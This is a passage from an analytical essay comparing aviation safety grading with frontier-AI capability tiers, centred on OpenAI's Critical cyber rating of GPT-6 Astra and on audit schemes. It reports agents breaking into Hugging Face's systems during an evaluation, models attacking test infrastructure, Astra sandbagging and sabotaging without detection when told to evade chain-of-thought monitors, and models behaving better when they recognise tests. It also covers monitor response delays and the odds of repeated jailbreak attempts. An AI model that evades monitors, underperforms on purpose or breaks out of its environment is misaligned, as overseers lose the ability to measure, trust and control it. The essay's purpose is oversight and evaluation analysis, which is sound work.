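That limit is common. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its perception is correct. A monitor that calculates a safe braking distance to every detected pedestrian cannot account for one the detector missed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) therefore treats whether a monitor is feasible as a separate design problem. For aircraft, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring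 Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds that monitoring methods come from separate research communities and each covers only part of the risk. The paper applies its framework to vision-based landing, where the monitor faces much the same difficulty as the network.

The split is convincing when a monitor can recognise a dangerous output without understanding the scene. Skoglund and colleagues' battery monitor can, because voltage and temperature show whether charging is dangerous. The radar check against needless braking nearly can. But to catch a missed pedestrian or a road mistaken for a motorway, a monitor has to interpret the scene about as well as the network does, so a QM rating for the network is much less convincing.

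Some developers accept this and build the monitor from learned components. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several different AI perception models examine the area around the car where an object would be an immediate hazard. A majority must confirm each object before the car uses the detection, and the monitor flags excessive disagreement. This should remove many false detections, but if two of three models miss a pedestrian, the monitor may discard the only correct result. The models also need an assurance level, because no conventional component remains to meet the integrity requirement.

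## GPT-6 Astra and the capability tiers of frontier developers

A hazard analysis starts from a component's intended use, but frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no single use. The same model may plan one user's holiday and look for security flaws in another user's server. Developers therefore grade the model itself by the most dangerous things it can do, and they must add stronger safeguards once it reaches a capability threshold.

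In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest grade in its scheme because of the model's ability to break into computer systems. It was the first model to receive that grade. Most of the public evidence about the decision comes from OpenAI.

### One size of harm, two thresholds

The scheme is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. It covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far more than the loss of a full airliner would cause.

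OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm. To qualify, a capability must offer a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must either strike at once or be impossible to reverse. Each category has two thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
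| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training to make known threats | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production cycle without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
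| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

In aviation, a higher grade means a failure could do more harm. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds both concern severe harm, so everything OpenAI tracks would already be at level A on aviation's severity scale. The thresholds differ in how much the model adds to the danger. A High model makes existing kinds of attack much easier, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

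A model that reaches High needs security controls against theft. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A High cyber model also needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before OpenAI's staff can use it on a large scale. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be when it published the framework, so it added a rule to halt further development until it had.

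### Who assigns the tier, and on what evidence

Any model that could plausibly reach a new threshold first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that can recommend a tier or ask for slower tests, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

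The panel only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and chair, makes the final decision, and can act without consulting it. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision. The panel is much less independent than the assessor car makers need at ASIL D. Outside testing is optional at both tiers.

OpenAI has since brought in more outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR, for example, will assess monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is an improvement, but under the framework OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model.

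Crossing a threshold adds a Safeguards Report but doesn't make the tests more demanding, because the tests determine the model's tier. In the report, staff list how the deployment could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, and how well those safeguards work. They also choose how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. The framework gives examples, such as counting how often hired attackers succeed, but OpenAI describes them as illustrative and sets no figures. The report therefore resembles the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 more than the list of objectives in DO-178C.

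Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is much easier than showing that software almost never fails, which can take three billion hours of testing. Breaking into a hardened browser once is enough to show that a model can do it. Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder. A model that fails every test may only have needed better tools or a better prompt, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To address this, OpenAI either finds tests that overcome sandbagging or assumes a cautious upper bound on the model's capability.

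### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

When it published *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as having reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra had done so well in tests over the previous few days that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the company's new security requirements. It also began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with tools.

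OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation formal 25 days later, on 1 September. Its first piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. During this test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

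Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that started when the browser opened a web page file, escaped the sandbox, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

These results are impressive, but they don't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The published evidence covers one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. The line between the tiers is also unclear, because OpenAI counted working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws as a High capability in *Strengthening cyber resilience*. Critical then differs from High mostly in the number of systems and the absence of human help, and OpenAI has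 not said how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI was right to choose the higher tier anyway. If it had waited for Astra to break into dozens of critical systems, the safeguards would have come too late. EASA similarly advises applicants who cannot decide between two AI levels to choose the higher one.

### What the tier changed

In July, during a cyber evaluation that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI was changing its practices in response to both this incident and the suspected tier. The table below separates the changes by cause as far as OpenAI's accounts allow.

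| Measure | Models affected | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Latest models meant for release | July incident |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools | Sol and anything more capable | July incident |
| Monitoring of every use with tools | Astra | Possible Critical tier |
| Strictest isolation of research work | Astra, cyber models and other cyber work | Possible Critical tier |
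| Limits on advanced cyber functions | Astra | Critical tier |

The pause in training, the best-known measure, was therefore mostly a reaction to an accident. OpenAI kept the largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements.

The tier changed how OpenAI handled the finished model. *Path to Astra* says that only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first, and that more defenders would follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets a model trained to refuse such requests, with classifiers that check for misuse and another system that watches for unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these checks may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

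OpenAI's staff could not use Astra as a coding agent until it had passed a set of alignment tests, and at first only some staff could use it this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these conditions as new. They are the clearest case of a higher tier leading to more evidence as well as more safeguards.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour, even though such a program can attack a computer in seconds. The version for customers stops suspicious activity automatically.

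### How good the safeguards are

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That standard has no numerical target, so outsiders have to judge the published results themselves.

On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If the model refuses each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, it withstands *n* of them with probability *r*ⁿ. At 91.5%, the chance of withstanding eight attempts is

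0.915⁸ ≈ 0.49,

so an attacker would probably get through by the eighth. To have a 95% chance of withstanding a hundred attempts, the model would have to refuse 99.95% of them.

Real attempts are not independent, since some tricks never work and others work every time. The figure also leaves out the classifiers and the bans on users who keep trying. OpenAI recognises the basic problem, since the model passes another test in the system card only if it gives no harmful help in any of an attacker's attempts. Still, the calculation shows why a refusal rate is not very informative without a set number of attempts that the model must withstand.

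The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is more encouraging. OpenAI gave the model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby, to see whether it would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. By the rule used earlier for error-free tests, a hundred tests without an attempt would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in all settings.

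However, the monitors depend partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that it found this behavior mostly by instructing the model to evade, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol in ordinary tests.

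The finding does not undermine the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a successful break-in. But if OpenAI tests a successor for a different dangerous capability and finds nothing, it will be harder to tell whether the model lacks the capability or is hiding it.

### A halt rule without a published standard

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August it instead paused the work that did not meet its new requirements and let the rest continue.

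OpenAI can argue that the new requirements were the missing standard and that it halted everything that fell short of them, which is a reasonable reading of the rule's purpose. However, a car maker would have a hard time convincing an assessor if it wrote the requirements for ASIL D while its car was already in testing. The framework's detailed security list is also for High models, and OpenAI has not published an equivalent list for Critical ones, so nobody outside the company can check Astra against the standard that was supposed to end the halt.

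The rule was clearer in OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which allowed the company to develop a model further only if it scored "high" or below with its safeguards in place, and to deploy it only if it scored "medium" or below. The second version dropped the lower tiers and stopped scoring models with their safeguards in place, a method OpenAI called flawed. Instead, it assesses each safeguard separately. The new method is more informative but leaves more to judgement, because "sufficiently minimize" is harder to check than a score.

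The current framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. Aviation has no similar provision. A manufacturer can't use a competitor's dangerous aircraft as grounds for a lower assurance level, and a regulator that sets the same rules for both removes the temptation to match a competitor's lower standards.

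OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, but it seems not to have published a third version since. It has added new practices alongside the old text. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, another term for an assurance argument. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

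By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release to outside customers. Because these reviews depend on the stage a model has reached, they can also apply below the Critical tier. OpenAI was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to gain more time to meet its safety standards.

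OpenAI had another reason for caution after a configuration error on 20 September gave a model in training limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November statement, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The longest part of the delay is now the time people need to decide on the order.

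The Critical tier now covers quite different products. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI released to a few vetted customers on 5 November. It helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Astra has the same rating, but anyone with a suitable subscription can use its ordinary functions. Whereas the assurance level of Daedalean's landing network changed when the pilot's role changed, OpenAI's rating stays with the model, and the company controls the danger by restricting who can use which functions.

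### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The two other leading schemes divide risks in much the same way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI draws the line between High and Critical in roughly the same place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protection.

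The schemes differ more in what follows:

| Developer | Who assigns the tier | What grows with it | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leadership, with advice from an internal panel | Safeguards, and a report on how well they work | No release at High; at Critical, no further development either until a standard exists |
| Anthropic | The company itself | Safeguards, with risks explained in published reports | No general commitment to pause since version 3.0 |
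| Google DeepMind | The company itself | Safeguards, and a safety case once the model reaches a CCL | No general release until an internal body accepts the safety case |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The argument for the change is that one careful company can't make the world safer by stopping if less careful ones continue. OpenAI makes a similar argument for matching its safeguards to the competition, but Anthropic's goes further because it affects whether the company continues development at all. A capability tier is much less useful if missing its requirements has no fixed consequence.

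DeepMind's scheme comes closest to scaling the required evidence with a model's danger, since only a model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL) needs a safety case. But the requirement increases in a single step. None of the three developers requires ten times as many tests for a more dangerous model, or a second team to repeat them.

### Compute and revenue as legal triggers

Capability is hard to use as a legal threshold because somebody would have to test every model before knowing whether the law applied to it, so laws use quantities that are easier to establish. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

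A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word pieces in the training data.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion word pieces takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which is a great advantage. But the result shows only that a model is large. A small model trained on a large model's outputs can be more dangerous than its own compute suggests, and better methods can make newer models more capable for the same number of operations. OpenAI avoids the problem by also testing small or updated models when their abilities rise unexpectedly.

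Illinois's SB 315 uses a company's revenue to determine whether it needs independent audits, whereas aviation authorities do not use a manufacturer's sales to set a component's assurance level. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford an audit, and perhaps to how many people use their models. But it is a worse guide to hazard than compute, because a start-up with few customers could train a model that is very good at designing pathogens.

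Both triggers determine which developers have duties, while the strictness of those duties varies with tiers the developers define themselves. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, developers define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and decide in advance what risk they will accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary for the code and also serves as the safety framework that California requires.

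This second document counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The top cyber tier nevertheless has almost the same wording in both. If OpenAI had based the tiers on the size of the harm, a financial threshold hundreds of times lower should have changed them, so it probably wrote the cyber tiers first and fitted them to the law later.

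OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, brings it back as "harmful manipulation" but has no developed tiers for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing before release.

### Where autonomy comes in

Autonomy appears in several places in these schemes, starting with the capability thresholds, though none has a separate scale for it like EASA's AI levels. The Critical threshold for cyber capability requires a model to work "without human intervention" or from only a general goal, so a model that needs an expert's help at every step would stay at High, however good its advice was. The AI research thresholds also rise with autonomy, from a good assistant for human researchers to a system that replaces them.

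The Preparedness Framework also lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction, as a research subject without tiers. However, a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category needs a report on safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and one way to meet this requirement is to show that the model can't act autonomously. A lack of autonomy can therefore make up for weaker safeguards, much as a watchful driver lowers an ASIL.

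The Frontier Governance Framework grades autonomy under "loss of control". At tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts. At tier 2, it is broadly equal to an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods, and can hide so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory, and its table gives no specific safeguards for each tier. This matters for Astra, which could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. That falls short of "reliably", but nobody has defined how often a model must succeed to count as reliable.

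All of these grades measure what a model could do by itself, whereas EASA's AI level measures what its designers allow it to do. Astra is Critical both when it answers a question in a chat window, where a person can check the answer before using it, and when it works all night on a company's servers, where nobody may be watching.

OpenAI's limits on internal use come closer to EASA's idea, because their stages work like informal grades of authority. In the research stage, OpenAI now trains frontier models in sandboxes with no live internet access. Once a model has passed its safety review, employees can give it practical work and wider access. In 2025, DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its more advanced thresholds for AI research, because such models could do harm inside the company before they are released to customers.

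OpenAI also treats supervised and unsupervised work slightly differently after release. If the monitor interrupts Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and let it continue. If a customer's own software is running Astra through the programming interface, there may be no one to review the action, so OpenAI stops the task. The rule is sensible, but it depends on which product the customer uses, so a Codex user who approves every request without reading it is still treated as supervising Astra.

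## Whether criticality grading could work for frontier models

In most frontier schemes, a higher capability tier brings stronger safeguards but little extra checking. In January 2026, a new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in its paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. These are closer to aviation's levels because they determine how deeply outsiders examine a developer. Miles Brundage founded AVERI because he thinks AI companies should not assess themselves (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). He had led policy research at OpenAI for seven years (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

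### Four levels of confidence in an audit

An AAL describes how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a developer. At each higher level, auditors work longer, see more confidential material and rely less on the developer's own claims.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they might conclude | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, outside access to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment |
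| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, safety documents, staff interviews, and the model without its safeguards | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release rule | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
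| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records, and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

A high level does not mean the company is safe, since auditors could conclude with great confidence at AAL-3 that its safeguards are very poor.

AVERI wants auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. For example, the developer may use a more powerful model internally with wider permissions, or relax a filter a week after the auditors leave. The paper calls such mistakes abstraction errors. Aviation avoids many of them by approving one fixed version of a component, but frontier developers change their products constantly.

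The paper estimates, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the upper levels several million dollars a year. Auditors could already work at AAL-1 in January 2026, and the paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

In DO-178C, the harm a failure could cause determines the level. AVERI defines what each AAL requires but mostly leaves open which level applies, so someone still has to supply a rule for assigning them. The paper says that higher levels may suit more worrying risks, or companies with strong incentives to cut corners, but it recommends only AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

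In aviation and car safety, that rule depends on four premises: the component has a bounded function, analysis can establish how bad a failure would be, the extra work at a higher grade reduces errors, and the harm comes after approval. Each premise is much harder to defend for a frontier model.

### A model without a single function

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI evaluation with type certification, in which an aviation authority approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. No authority has a standard test for "generic" vehicles, because requirements depend on where and how people will use them. General-purpose models present much the same problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that the possible failures of agents built on language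 models are open-ended, so developers cannot list them during design. Without such a list, nobody can identify the worst failure and use it to set the criticality level.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. If developers assumed this worst case, every frontier model would get the top grade, and the grades would not help them decide where to focus their effort.

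They suggest the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a developer keeps reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, but it gives no stopping point if the harm really is infinite, because no cost is then too high for even a tiny reduction in its probability.

A deployment is easier to grade than the model itself, because a deployed model has a specific function, such as sorting invoices. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) assigns each deployment a risk tier while developers are still specifying the task, and puts medical AI and infrastructure control in its critical tier. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging agents against the requirements of each field, such as power grids,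 with graded certification modelled on aviation and car safety.

This is the right place to start, but it works only if the boundary of the deployment holds. A cabin-light controller can't move the rudder, because no wire connects them. A model that can find unknown flaws in software might reach systems that nobody connected it to. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without the deployment's limits. The severity of a failure therefore depends partly on what the model can do, even when its official job is harmless.

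### Grades that depend on a test score

EASA and Daedalean rated the same landing display differently because they expected different things of the pilot. A third party can examine that disagreement by reading both analyses. A model's capability, however, has to be measured in experiments, and the score depends on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through good prompts, tools or further training.

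Suppose a model can build a dangerous exploit once in every thousand attempts. Auditors who make a hundred attempts have about a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes ten thousand attempts is almost certain to succeed. More attempts would help the auditors, but not if success requires a tool they never gave the model.

The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction *r* of the situations that it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in the ones it does. If it recognises a fraction *q* of the tests, the auditors will see misbehaviour in only

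(1 − *q*) × *r*

of them. After 300 tests without an incident, the 95% upper bound on this visible rate is about 1%. If the model recognises 95% of the tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1% / 0.05 = 20%. Auditors at AAL-2 begin to look for such behaviour with access to the model's internals, but nobody has a reliable way to measure *q*.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that widening the scope "from model to system to multi-agent" adds sources of variation to the result. This complicates grading because groups of highly autonomous agents are likely to need the highest grades, and their measurements are the least reliable.

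Hazard analysis also depends on judgement, and analysts can miss a failure. However, a model, unlike an aircraft display, can become more dangerous months after release because somebody finds a better way to prompt it. If its measured capability rose, its grade would have to rise too.

### Which practices are known to work

There is little evidence that a higher grade produces safer software, even for DO-178C, which has been used for decades. Feakins and colleagues note that other industries base their safety requirements on established regulations and standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks. They compare frontier developers' capability levels with safety integrity levels (SILs), which many industries use to grade protective functions such as emergency shutdown valves. Industry standards usually support SILs, whereas frontier developers set capability levels under voluntary commitments.

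A few frontier practices do have measured effects. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on deliberative alignment, a training method that reduced scheming (secretly working against the developers' intentions) from over 10% to under 1% in tests. OpenAI's refusal figures for GPT-6 Astra are another example, and they can be compared with the SILs that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce:

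| Level | How often the protection may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Astra refused 91.5% of the trick requests, and its 8.5% failure rate falls within SIL 1. It would need to refuse 99.95% to withstand a hundred attempts reliably, which would be SIL 3.

The comparison gives a useful sense of scale, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is. Attackers search for prompts that work and share them with others, whereas pressure surges don't occur because a shutdown valve is likely to stick. A failure rate on a fixed set of prompts can therefore become outdated in a day. The scheming result has a similar weakness, because it covers only what the model did in tests.

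For most other practices, including safety cases, attacks by hired experts, and audits, nobody knows how much more safety comes from doing more of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* requires independent attack testing and formal safety analysis in its critical tier, but describes its scheme as "not yet validated". The AALs rest mainly on reasoning about what auditors could find with a given amount of access, since only the lowest level had been tried in early pilots.

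Researchers could test the AALs directly by training models with known hidden flaws, then asking one team to audit them at AAL-1 and another at AAL-2. If the first team found 8 of 20 flaws and the second found 15, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 19% to 64% and 51% to 91%. These overlap, so the researchers would need more flaws to be sure that the deeper audit was better, let alone by how much. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, the experiment would give the AALs a kind of evidence that DO-178C's levels have never had.

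### Harm during the test

Aircraft can also crash before approval, but the danger mostly stays near the aircraft, and a trained crew can fly the prototype away from cities. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an evaluation meant to measure how dangerous OpenAI's agents were. A grade that depended on the evaluation's result would have come too late, because the evaluation caused the harm.

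One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, though NPR describes a series of cases in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. The incident does show that approval for release is the wrong point at which to start safety work on a model that can attack other computers.

Feakins and colleagues make the related criticism that many safety cases for frontier AI argue only that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, engineers make a system safe through decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin before training, with choices such as whether to change the training data so that the model learns less about weapons, and to continue until the developer retires the model.

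The criticism is somewhat harsh on the researchers who introduced safety cases to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment decisions and said developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing to train. Buhl and colleagues also briefly discuss the rest of the model's life. A narrow framework was a reasonable first attempt in 2024, when release seemed the most important decision, but a safety case that starts at release is much harder to defend after July 2026.

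In aviation, software is assigned its level before anybody writes it, which suggests a remedy. AI developers can't work out a level from a model's function, but they could assign a provisional tier before training, based on the planned computing power and the previous model's results. The training and test environments would have to meet that tier's requirements, and later tests could raise the tier. OpenAI did something similar when it planned as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity.

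A forecast can be wrong. If developers always assume one tier higher than they expect, some of their isolation will be unnecessary, but that seems a minor problem compared with letting an agent into another company's systems.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with perfect measurements, someone would still have to decide where to set a threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish between compute, capability and risk thresholds. They would use compute thresholds, such as the EU's, only to select models for closer examination, and they consider capability thresholds a better guide to danger. A risk threshold states the limit directly as a likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime.

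They consider risk thresholds the most principled because these thresholds concern the harm itself. The same unit, such as expected deaths, can measure the risk from both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company is less likely to be strict about one and careless about the other. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable.

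The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There is little data from past incidents, and companies that must stay under a limit have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to proceed. This is a good compromise because, although the risk estimate is still uncertain, the company has to make it openly and before it has a finished model to sell.

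Criticality grading would also fill a gap in the existing tiers. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to consider whether a capability could cause great harm, but not how likely it was to. OpenAI's current framework requires a plausible route to severe harm, which still mostly concerns whether harm is possible.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to the whole approach. They argue that developers have replaced established safety practice with claims about capabilities, while keeping terms such as "safety case" that make the result look familiar. In traditional practice, society first decides how much risk to accept from a particular use, and a safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit. They criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using a safety case to help set the limit. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear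 risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with estimating the risk.

Their paper concerns military uses of AI, where the argument is strongest. A system that recommends targets has a specific function, and armed forces already have safety standards for it. A high score on general puzzles is very weak evidence that the system will identify the right building.

They dismissed dangerous capabilities as speculative in April 2025, well over a year before Astra's successful attacks on hardened software, and that dismissal now looks wrong. Traditional hazard analysis would also do little about an outsider who deliberately uses a correctly working model to attack a hospital. But they are right about who sets the limits. OpenAI's leadership decides both what its tiers mean and whether its own model meets them, a power no aircraft maker has. Koessler and colleagues agree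 that regulators are the most legitimate people to define acceptable risk.

Developers defend capability triggers on practical grounds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes the fullest case for what he calls if-then commitments, under which a company adds certain safeguards if a model gains a certain capability. He compares them to an early product that a company releases with known weaknesses and then improves. He thinks waiting for mature risk research could easily take decades. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that establishing risk limits can take years or decades, but they conclude that governments should start on it, not that companies should set the limits in the meantime.

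Karnofsky is right that a rough trigger is better than none while the research continues. But a company that can revise its commitments can also weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general promise to pause. Aviation rules change too, but a manufacturer can't rewrite a rule that its own aircraft is about to fail. Quick revision would be much more reassuring if somebody outside the company had to approve any change that weakened a safeguard.

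### Parts worth borrowing

Some features of aviation and car grading, such as EASA's separation of harm from autonomy, don't depend on all four premises. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes five autonomy levels for agents. Agents at the lowest two levels are tools and advisers, and human oversight, filters and manual overrides can deal with most risks. Agents at the third level keep a memory and make plans, so they also need monitoring for unusual behaviour and a way to undo their actions. The top two levels require safeguards built into the whole system, because no person is close enough to step in.

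With such a scale, a frontier developer could see that the same model needs different safeguards in different jobs. The scale should describe the supervision that actually takes place.

Requiring more auditor independence at higher grades is the easiest feature to transfer, because it requires no theory of how models fail. AVERI already includes it. At AAL-1, auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also need cooling-off periods and income from a variety of clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay for the audit, and at AAL-4 governments would probably have to take part. The policy group ARI (2026) would go further by having the US government examine every covered developer from the start. Accredited private auditors could help, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

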